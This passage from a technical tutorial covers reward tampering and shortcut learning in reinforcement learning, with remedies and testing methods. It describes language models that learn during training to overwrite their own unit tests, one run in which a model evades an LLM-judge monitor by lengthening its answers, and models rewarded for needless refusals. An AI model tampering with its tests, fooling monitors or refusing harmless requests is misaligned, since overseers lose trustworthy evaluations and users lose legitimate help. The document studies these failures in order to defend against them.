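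Metoyer cautions against concluding that the agents became addicted to the button, because their policies were close to random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum for seven actions is 1.946. The median in the four DoorKey settings with the reset was between 1.84 and 1.94. An agent choosing at random would be expected to press the button on 14 percent of steps. The agents pressed it on 6 to 10 percent of steps at the slower growth rate and 19 to 27 percent at the faster rate.

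The training logs also suggest that most agents never learned the task. All but one of the 80 DoorKey seeds reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but ended in failure, only 7 had begun to succeed with any regularity before declining. Metoyer's safest summary is that PPO fails to learn the task, its policy stays diffuse, and its rate of pressing adjusts to how fast the needs grow. The paper's title and conclusion still call this wireheading, a term that suggests a more deliberate habit than the data show.

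Metoyer suggests a reason but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which keeps its needs near zero. The trained agents behaved almost randomly and collected 93 to 96 percent of the 0.75 internal reward available, so they had little more to gain from it. The frequent small rewards may also have masked the rare reward for reaching the goal.

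The internal reward resembles potential-based shaping with a potential of −D, but it omits the discount factor γ and does not set the potential to zero when the episode ends. As with potential-based shaping, having a reward whose optimal policy was good did not ensure that training would find that policy.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a cost from the reward for each press, in DoorKey with a growth rate of 1/160 and normalisation on.

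| Cost per press | Seeds solved | Median share of steps on the reset | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

On a smaller grid, Metoyer calculated the best policy exactly and found that it included tampering only when the penalty for pressing the button was below about 0.011. This matches the results in the table only loosely, because the small grid left out the need to explore and Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1. At a penalty of 0.1, the agents learned more slowly than agents without the button, but all of them eventually solved the task.

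A penalty for tampering works only if the system can detect each press. An engineer who can reliably detect the robot's restarts could also save the table of visited cells before each one, which would remove the problem without having to find the right penalty.

### Farming without the reset

Even without the reset, an agent could collect more reward by dropping the key and picking it up again each time its need to grasp had risen again. Metoyer counted a seed as farming if it failed the task and repeated such rewarded events more than five times per episode.

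| Growth rate in DoorKey | Farming, normalisation on | Farming, normalisation off |
|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 | Not tested |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 | Not tested |

Farming did not benefit the agent. If the need to grasp starts and ends a cycle at the same level, the relief from picking up the key equals what the agent lost while the need was growing, apart from discounting. Meanwhile, the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, the farming agents' internal return was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. The agent receives the relief all at once but loses the same amount gradually over many steps, which may lead a learner to overestimate the loop's value.

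Turning normalisation off stopped this kind of farming, but it doesn't prevent farming in general. When Metoyer replaced the capped reward with a fixed bonus for every pick-up, agents trained without normalisation farmed the bonus in all 20 seeds, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. Without normalisation, agents trained on the task reward alone also failed DoorKey in all 20 seeds. Metoyer therefore does not recommend turning normalisation off.

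KeyCorridor gave a different result. At growth rates of 1/160, 1/40 and 1/20, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but by the end the agents in all 60 seeds had stopped farming and solved the task. A farming problem in one environment may therefore not appear in a similar-looking one.

### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments. The experiments did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses, including several that would have given designers convenient rules. One was a formula that combined the growth rate, the discount factor γ and the size of the bonus into a single measure of the incentive to farm. It predicted that lowering γ to 0.95 would leave at most 2 of 10 seeds farming, but 7 farmed. For another setting, it predicted between 2 and 8 farming seeds, but none farmed.

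Another hypothesis was that agents farm because they discover the loop before the goal. Metoyer started some agents in the same room as the goal early in training, expecting no more than 4 of 20 to farm. Ten did, compared with 9 without the head start. Needs that grow back also didn't speed up learning. Agents with growing needs first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew. The benefit to learning seemed to come from the one-off rewards for the key and the door.

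Metoyer expected only 3 of 20 seeds to solve the task with a penalty of 0.1 per press, but all 20 did. The persistent farming predicted for KeyCorridor did not appear either.

Reporting these failures makes the successful predictions more credible, though the only evidence of when the predictions were written is Metoyer's own statement. A larger limitation is that almost every run used the same PPO settings, including the entropy coefficient, which sets how much the agent is rewarded for varying its choices. The failed agents were nearly random, so a different coefficient might change the main result. The detector for door events also missed every such event in the first episode of each of the 16 copies of the training environment.

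### Language models that can overwrite their tests

Metoyer's agents had a button made for tampering, but engineers who train language models to write code can give the models similar access through an ordinary mistake. The reward usually depends on whether the model's program passes a set of tests, and both run as code on the same machine.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) showed that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards could go on to tamper with their own reward. Researchers have since built simpler environments in which tampering emerges during ordinary training, without any instruction to cheat.

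One open-source example trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The environment loads its testing function, then runs the model's answer in the same program, so the answer can replace the function that is about to test it. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it. The reward is 3 for a correct answer, plus 0.5 for the proper format.

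Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09 percent of answers. In every run its developers observed, hacking became more common than correct solutions within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, 79 percent of answers to new problems passed only because they had replaced the tests. Another 14 percent solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests. The developers renamed the function for this evaluation, so the hack did not depend on the name used in training.

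They then tried two remedies that rely on a monitor to flag suspicious answers. One deducted 3 from the reward of a flagged answer, which cancelled the reward for correctness. The other, screening, left flagged answers out of the update. They tested three main kinds of monitor: a perfect monitor with access to the real tests, a probe, which was a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations, and a judge, which was another language model. They did three training runs for each combination of remedy and monitor.

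| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% of answers hacked | 0.9% of answers hacked |
| Probe | 0% of answers hacked | Hacking took over in 1 of 3 runs |
| Language-model judge | No run ended above 20% | Hacking took over in 2 of 3 runs |

With the perfect monitor, both remedies produced models that were better at coding than models trained in an environment without the loophole. The developers had not expected this and could not fully explain it. The judge was right only about half the time during training. It caught most hacks but also flagged many legitimate answers, and models trained with it were noticeably worse at coding. The developers also tried inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes the request afterwards. It gave some protection, but results varied widely between runs.

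One failed run shows how to set a penalty. The developers had made the perfect monitor wrong 10 percent of the time, so a hack kept its full reward of 3.5 one time in ten and otherwise received 0.5:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Wrong answers in the proper format earned 0.5, so hacking still earned more than an honest failure. If a monitor catches a share q of hacks and the penalty is P, the average reward for a hack is 3.5 − qP. For a hack to earn less than an honest failure, P must be greater than 3/q, which is about 3.3 when q is 0.9 and 6 when q is 0.5. A larger penalty also takes more reward from honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake. A penalty below this threshold risks hacking but doesn't make it certain, since smaller penalties with imperfect monitors prevented hacking in most runs.

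Screening can also fail when the monitor removes more than half of the answers, because the few hacks it misses then make up a large share of what remains, and training reinforces them. The model may also learn to avoid detection. In one run with the judge, the answers grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers.

### Rebound and the shortcut direction

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a similar setup to study how the hacking develops. They gave two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, permission to rewrite the tests but did not tell them to use it. Training went through the same three phases in all five seeds for each model. For roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own programs failed the new tests too. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. After about step 25,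 they went back to replacing the tests, now with ones that could not fail.

Whether the models returned to hacking depended partly on how much reward they could get by solving problems correctly. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, hacking returned sooner at lower limits. An engineer who sees tampering attempts stop after a few steps should not assume they have stopped for good, especially if the task is still too hard for the model.

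Wu and Tang then looked for a sign of hacking inside the models. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding, in which one sentence takes a shortcut and the other does the job properly. In one pair, for instance, a worker judged on closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or repairs the underlying fault. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, h, in its middle-to-late layers. Subtracting the numbers for the honest sentence from those for the shortcut sentence, and averaging over 60 of the pairs, gives the shortcut direction:

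d = average of (h_shortcut − h_honest)

A new answer's shortcut score is h · d, which is high when the answer's internal numbers, h, point the same way as d. The score correctly ordered all 20 held-out pairs. In training, a hack scored higher than a non-hack about 97 percent of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance.

Their remedy, Advantage Modification, uses the score to lower the reward of suspicious answers. It works with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that generates several answers to each problem and calculates each answer's advantage from how its reward compares with the group's average. The shortcut score is also compared with the group's average, giving a standardised score z. When z is above zero, the better of the two versions they tested replaces the reward r with

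r′ = r × (1 − α × σ(z))

where σ(z) is a standard curve that rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1, and α sets the strength. GRPO then calculates the advantages from the changed rewards. The other version subtracts α × z from the reward. The table applies both formulas to three invented answers.

| Answer | Original reward | z | Multiplied, α = 1 | Multiplied, α = 2 | Subtracted, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
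| Successful hack | 3.5 | 1 | 0.94 | −1.62 | 1.5 |
| Correct solution | 3.5 | 0.2 | 1.58 | −0.35 | 3.1 |
| Wrong answer that runs | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this example, only multiplication with α = 2 makes the hack worth less than a wrong answer. This may help explain why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hacking from 84 to 25 percent. But at α = 2 the formula removes the whole reward from any answer with an above-average score, even a correct one. Every group with varied scores has such answers, even if it contains no hacks. In practice, this did little harm to coding. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0 percent of LeetCode problems when trained with the remedy and 15.2 percent when trained without it.

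The next table shows how often models hacked the tests on new problems after being trained with access to them. Wu and Tang did not try the judge on the Qwen models.

| Model | No remedy | Language-model judge | Advantage Modification, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | Not tested | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | Not tested | 16.0% |

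The remedy also restored much of the models' coding ability. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0 percent of LeetCode problems with it and 1.2 percent without it. But the remedy's advantage over a judge with a very general prompt was fairly small, and the published results have no error bars. Wu and Tang say the judge did worse because it acts only while the model is generating answers, but elsewhere they describe the judge as a penalty applied in training, which doesn't fit that explanation.

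Anyone reproducing the method also has to decide which activations to use. The formula as described uses those from the last token of the prompt, but every answer in a group has the same prompt, so they would all get the same score. The analysis of hacking uses each answer's own activations, and the remedy probably does too.

### Removing access

Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting a model's access to the tests is generally simpler than changing how it learns, and their results favour restricting access. Phi-4-mini and Llama models trained without access rewrote the tests in only 2.5 and 1.9 percent of answers when later given access. Each also solved more LeetCode problems than the same model trained with access, whichever remedy was used. A coding environment can restrict access by running the tests in a separate process that the model's program cannot write to. The robot's designer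 could keep the table of visited cells on a computer that the dock does not restart.

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They also recommend removing the incentive to tamper. For function tampering, the agent can judge its possible futures by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a later change to the function. Such an agent may still resist correction. In the first grid, an agent that plans for how its future self will behave avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, whereas one that ignores the effect of future changes does not avoid the user and collects diamonds once corrected.

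To address input tampering, the designer can base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the latest camera image. An agent that tapes fake diamonds to the lens knows that it did so, and its belief about where the real diamonds are need not change. However, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be difficult when they are encoded in the internal numbers of a neural network.

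Both proposals concern what an ideal agent would have reason to do, and Everitt and colleagues left practical algorithms to later work. In Metoyer's experiments, PPO failed even though the best policy solved the task, so removing the incentive to tamper may not be enough. Designers who can't remove the agent's access to what the reward reads should also train the agent with and without the tampering action and compare how well it does the task.

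## Testing for shortcuts in observations, learned rewards and learned dynamics

A shortcut can pass every check described so far. The delivery robot that follows the yellow stripe earns the right reward for the right outcome in every training episode, and it never alters the data used to compute that reward. As long as the stripe leads to the correct door, this robot takes the same actions and earns the same returns as one that reads the address, so training does not favor either. To tell them apart, someone has to create an episode in which the stripe leads somewhere else.

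By contrast, a task metric can expose a loophole during training. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. The agents got fairly high scores without completing the level, so counting completed levels reveals the problem without changing the game.

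The misleading pattern behind a shortcut is often in what the agent observes. It can also be in a reward learned from examples or in a learned model of how the environment responds to actions.

### Pong agents that watched the opponent

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In the Atari version, the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions in every tenth frame. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable guide for an agent than the ball.

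The researchers discovered that agents use this pattern because they had built some whose decisions people can read. These agents, called SCoBots, list the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the vertical distance between two objects, and then choose a move with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This did no harm in the ordinary game, where scores run from −21 to 21. The SCoBots averaged 17.2, compared with 16.4 for agents that learned from images and 14.6 for human players.

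Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent, which kept playing as before. Both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a decision, had not revealed this weakness, because they marked the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played as intended. Such a map can show that an agent uses the opponent's paddle, but not that it uses the paddle to work out where the ball is.

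Delfosse and colleagues tested whether the agents had failed because the game is too hard without a visible opponent. They removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects and trained them again. The new agents could play both versions, with an average score of 17.5 in the ordinary game. Agents with an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also stopped relying on the opponent.

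### Simpler versions of familiar games

An agent that fails in a changed game may have relied on a shortcut, or the change may have made the game harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore tested agents mainly on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 variations of Atari games.

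One variation of Pong stops the opponent's paddle while the ball travels towards the agent, so the opponent's position is still visible but misleading. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road and the score counts crossings. One variation stops all the cars. The table gives typical scores over 30 episodes for six training algorithms.

| Algorithm | Pong | Pong, opponent stops | Freeway | Freeway, cars stopped |
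|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 27 | 0 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 32 | 0 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 31 | 8 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 33 | 35 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 33 | 0 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 34 | 0 |

Blüml and colleagues tested about 130 people on 15 of the games to check that the variations were no harder than the originals. Each person practised one game, played it for 15 minutes and then played a variation for another 15 minutes. People did better on the variation in 13 of the games, slightly worse in one and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze. IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that learned from images, but its performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games.

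The comparison favours people somewhat, since they could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation and the agents could not. It still shows that most of the changed games are easy for anyone who understands the original.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts throughout. The Pong scores support this well, because the change affects only the opponent and researchers had already measured how closely the opponent tracks the ball. The Freeway scores are harder to interpret. When another variation stopped the cars at the edge, PPO made 39 crossings and M-DQN made 40, more than in the ordinary game. These agents can evidently cross when cars are stationary, but they fail when the cars are parked in other positions. They may be waiting for the cars to move, or they may fail because the image is unfamiliar.

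A low score can also be a sign of a loophole rather than a shortcut. When a variation of Kangaroo removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, DQN's score dropped from 9,669 to 19 and PPO's from 13,525 to 0. An agent that earned its points by punching monkeys would score nothing without them, even if it had understood the original scoring perfectly.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin, which ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin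 and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which they distinguish from a failure of capability. An agent that falls into a pit or gets stuck has lost its skill in the new levels. An agent that runs past the coin to the far wall has kept its skill and uses it for the wrong purpose. Their formal definition requires a low test reward and the condition

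p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

on average over the agent's test episodes τ. Here p_agent is the probability of an episode if the policy is pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards, and p_device is its probability under a range of policies with no such aim. The calculation is rarely practical outside small grid worlds, but the idea behind it is useful. A tester should record where the agent went as well as whether it succeeded.

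The success rate alone can be misleading because the path to the end of a level often passes through the coin, so an agent can collect it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate of accidental collection by making the coin invisible. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than this estimate predicted, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

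Langosco and colleagues also varied the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of them greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, agents later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

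In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward doesn't make this choice wrong, because every training goal was both yellow and a line. The designer has to decide whether color or shape matters and then include episodes that separate them.

Agents can learn a shortcut even from an imperfect correlation in training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest used up a key, and keys were scarce, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the delay lowered their discounted return.

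### A reward model with too few examples

When a person can't supply the reward all the time, designers sometimes train a neural network to predict it. The network can learn a pattern that fits its training examples but fails elsewhere, and the agent will train on the network's predictions even when they are wrong.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a caregiver and a learner in a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles. The caregiver gave the learner a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square, and each move forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square because it was no longer rewarded for doing so. A second learner had used the caregiver's rewards to train an internal reward model, a network that predicts the reward from the state and the action. After the caregiver left, this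 learner trained on the predictions and kept reaching the square as reliably as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward model also helped in unfamiliar grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners in grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. Learners that kept training on the internal reward did significantly better than learners with frozen policies, and not significantly worse than learners that still received the caregiver's rewards. The reward model may have generalized better than the policy because predicting the reward for one move is easier than choosing a whole route.

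By contrast, when the researchers trained the reward model on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, while the number of goals it reached fell. The learner had found loops where the model's predictions were inconsistent, and it went around them without reaching the square.

A reward model can have a low average error and still make a loop worth more than the goal. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 0.05 for every step of a loop, half of which are turns and half moves forward. Over a 20-step episode, the errors add 1 and the ten forward moves subtract 0.45, leaving 0.55. Reaching the square earns 0.4 at most. In the original experiments, each doubling of the data cut the model's squared error to about a tenth. If that held throughout, the undertrained model's error would have been several thousand times larger.

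Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call this reward hacking, which fairly describes the learner's behaviour. The fault in the reward model is closer to a shortcut, since its predictions fit the examples it had seen. Average prediction error on recorded episodes would not reveal the loops unless the recordings contained them, so the designer has to check the reward model on episodes produced by the policy trained with it.

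### Verifiers that count words

A hand-written verifier, like a learned reward, can rely on features that usually accompany a good answer. Training then produces answers that have those features but aren't good.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models that can read images, in sizes from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model saw a picture and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward scored only the outcome:

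| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ambiguous | 2 | 0.5 |

This table ranks the two responses correctly for risky and harmless questions. The trouble starts when the model can't tell which kind it faces. If p is the probability that a question is risky, and we ignore ambiguous questions, refusing has the higher expected reward when

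3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p)

which means when p is above one third. The main training set had 234 risky and 415 harmless questions, so 36 percent were risky. A model that refuses everything would average about 0.12, while a model that answers everything would average −0.12. Refusing without looking at the picture is therefore the better of the two, and for ambiguous questions the reward favours refusal outright.

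A second reward reduced the weight on this decision and gave up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer. A third also checked for visual evidence, giving credit for naming things on a list of what the picture showed and deducting points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. Naming a quarter of the listed things earned 0.375, whether or not the answer used them sensibly.

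A much larger model then judged whether each answer was a hack, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply that ignored the picture. The next table shows the percentage of hacked answers when the training and test questions were clearly risky or harmless.

| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| With reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
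| With reference answer and evidence words | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less, but size did not make up for a poor reward. On 54.9 percent of questions, the judge preferred the 32-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning to the version trained with the outcome-only reward. With the reference answer, this fell to 26.4 percent. Adding ambiguous questions raised the hacking rate under every reward, to 48.1 percent for the smallest model with the outcome-only reward.

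To test whether reinforcement learning had encouraged the hacks, Yao and colleagues also examined the subset of answers that the training reward scored higher than the earlier model's answer to the same question. If, for example, hacks make up 40 percent of all answers but 60 percent of these apparent improvements, training disproportionately rewards hacks. They found this pattern with both the outcome-only and the reference-answer rewards.

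Counting evidence words slightly raised the hacking rate at every size. In a separate task about charts, Yao and colleagues used a language model as the verifier, and checking the evidence lowered the rate from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but the two experiments differ in task as well as verifier. The safety test also had only 320 questions, so a difference of 2.2 points is about seven answers and could easily be chance at any one size. The consistent increase across all four sizes is better evidence. In the chart task, the same model verified answers in training and served as the judge, which may have favoured that verifier.

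Yao and colleagues compared training algorithms using a deliberately absurd reward, which gave 5 for one exact refusal sentence and usually −1 for anything else. The hacking rate was 48 to 53 percent with GRPO and 67 to 68 percent with RLOO, a method that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2 percent in the smallest model to 45.5 percent at 8 billion parameters.

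They attribute GRPO's resistance to its rescaling of rewards within each group. If one of eight answers earns 5 and the rest earn −1, RLOO gives the high-scoring answer an advantage of 6. GRPO gives it about 2.6, because it subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation. GRPO was also the slowest to reach a high reward, so some of its apparent robustness may just be slower learning, which would be a disadvantage with a good reward.

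### Exploiting a learned model of the environment

Real trials can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so designers sometimes train the policy inside a learned transition model, also called a world model. The model learns from recorded experience to predict the next state given the current state and action. Training the policy on these predictions favours whatever actions lead to the highest predicted return.

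This search tends to select plans that the model overvalues. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 7.5, although it is also worth 5. A policy trained for long enough can search through far more than 100 possibilities and steer towards states that the recorded experience barely covers.

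In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters in VizDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom. The score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained one network to compress each frame, and trained a second to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained the policy entirely on these predictions.

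In an early attempt, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It could also make fireballs disappear as they formed. No such trick exists in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by raising its temperature, τ, which made its predictions more random.

| Temperature τ | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
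|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policy almost always survived inside the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. At these temperatures, the model rarely predicted that a monster would fire. More randomness prevented the policy from relying on this error, but too much made the model poor for training. A designer who went by scores inside the model would choose 0.10, the worst temperature in the table, so designers have to test policies in the real game to choose the temperature.

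Another defence is to train several models on the same data and see where they disagree. MOPO, a method that Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

r′ = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The uncertainty comes from the spread of the models' predictions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an unfamiliar action has a predicted reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.3, while a familiar one has 0.6 and 0.05. With λ = 2, the penalty lowers their rewards to 0.4 and 0.5, so the policy prefers the familiar action. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) is stricter and ends the simulated episode with a low reward when the models disagree by more than a set amount.

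*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) uses several models and keeps improving the policy only while it gets better in most of them. It then collects new experience from the real environment. All these methods can fail because models trained on the same recordings can all be wrong in the same way, and then their agreement is no evidence that they are right. If no recorded episode contains a wet floor, every model may predict that the delivery robot can brake normally on one.

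*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) builds on the same idea, penalising uncertain model predictions while training robot policies from recorded data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which calculated how far ahead an agent can safely plan, gives a theoretical reason to keep simulated episodes short as well. Restarting them often from recorded real states leaves less time for errors to accumulate.

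### Breaking one correlation at a time

Testing starts with a list of the features that correlated with success in training. An engineer can make this list by recording episodes and measuring which features predict the reward or the right action, as Delfosse and colleagues did for the opponent's paddle. Some of the recordings should come from random play or a different policy, since an agent's own behavior can create correlations that the environment doesn't contain.

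The engineer then changes one feature and keeps everything else, including the task, the same. For the delivery robot, the engineer runs tests with the usual stripe, with no stripe, and with a stripe that leads to the loading bay when the parcel belongs elsewhere. A control test keeps the correct stripe but changes something that should not matter, such as the colour of the walls. The following invented results are percentages of 100 deliveries in each test.

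| Robot | Correct stripe | No stripe | Misleading stripe | Correct stripe, new wall colour | Ends at loading bay, no stripe | Ends at loading bay, misleading stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 95 | 94 | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 97 | 31 | 4 | 96 | 8 | 93 |
| C | 96 | 52 | 55 | 50 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 97 | 88 | 61 | 95 | 2 | 35 |

Robot A doesn't depend on the stripe. Robot B has learned the shortcut. When the stripe is misleading, its success rate collapses and it travels competently to the place the stripe indicates, but it still does well with the new wall colour. Robot C is merely fragile, because any unfamiliar change halves its success rate and it doesn't go to the loading bay when the stripe is misleading. Robot D can read the address but still gives the stripe some weight, which the test without a stripe would barely have revealed.

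The last two columns give a simple measure of how strongly the cue directs the robot:

cue effect = share that follow the misleading cue − share that end there without it

The difference is 0 points for A, 85 for B, −1 for C and 33 for D. The subtraction accounts for robots that reach the loading bay by accident, as the invisible coin does for agents in CoinRun. With 100 deliveries per test, two success rates near 50 percent can differ by as much as 14 points by chance, so detecting small effects takes many more trials.

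Masking a feature, as Delfosse and colleagues did by hiding the opponent, is often the easiest test to set up. It gives weaker evidence than making the feature misleading, since the masked image may confuse the agent just by being unfamiliar. Masking an irrelevant part of the image is a suitable control for this. The engineer also needs to show that the task is still possible with the feature masked, by testing either people or a policy trained without the feature.

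An engineer can run the equivalent test on a learned reward or a verifier by keeping the policy's answers and rescoring them with a second reward model trained on different examples, a stricter verifier or a person. If the original score rose during training and the new one fell, the policy has probably learned to satisfy the original scorer. The engineer can also edit the answers directly, for example by adding the names of objects in the picture to a useless refusal. A reliable verifier should not give the edited refusal a higher score.

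For a learned transition model, the engineer should run the finished policy in the real environment and compare the return and the events of each episode with the model's predictions. If a mistake would be dangerous, a robot can do this at low speed or in an empty corridor. Repeating the same actions in the model and in reality helps to find the step where they first diverge. Testing several policies also helps. If the policies with the highest predicted returns do worst in reality, as they did at low temperatures in VizDoom, training has optimized them past the point where the model is reliable.

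The engineer should keep some of these tests out of training. A robot trained with missing and misleading stripes may switch to another cue, such as the smell of the loading bay if the robot has a chemical sensor, and pass the old tests without reading the address. Blüml and colleagues warn that future agents could similarly overfit to HackAtari's published variations.

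## Detecting a split between reward and task performance during training

Tests with missing or misleading cues examine a policy after training. Some problems show up during training, but only if the engineer records more than the total reward. The delivery robot's return rises whether it delivers more parcels or circles the checkpoint more often, so the engineer can't tell from a chart of the return which behavior caused the increase.

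### What to log

| What to log | For the delivery robot | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Task metric on held-out episodes | Share of parcels delivered within 30 moves, in buildings not used for training | If it falls while the reward rises, the two have split |
| Each reward term, before and after weighting | Number of checkpoint entries, and the reward they earn | Which term caused a rise in the total |
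| Each term's share of the variance | How much of the difference between episodes comes from delivery | A share near zero means training mostly follows other terms |
| Episode length | Moves per episode | Growth towards the time limit suggests farming or waiting |
| Repeated paid events | Entries into the same checkpoint per episode | More than one suggests farming |
| Policy entropy | How evenly the robot spreads its choices among its three moves | A sharp fall means it has settled on one habit, perhaps too early |
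| Sampled episodes | Ten at random and the ten with the highest return | Behaviour that none of the counts cover |

People should review the highest-return episodes because hacks that increase the return will tend to be among them. If the robot hacks in 1 percent of episodes, a random sample of ten has only about a one in ten chance of including a hack.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends saving whole episodes along with the reward from each term and the version of the reward code. Engineers who later change the reward can then rescore old episodes without rerunning them. To limit storage, they can save every test episode but only a sample of the training episodes.

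### Why the weights mislead

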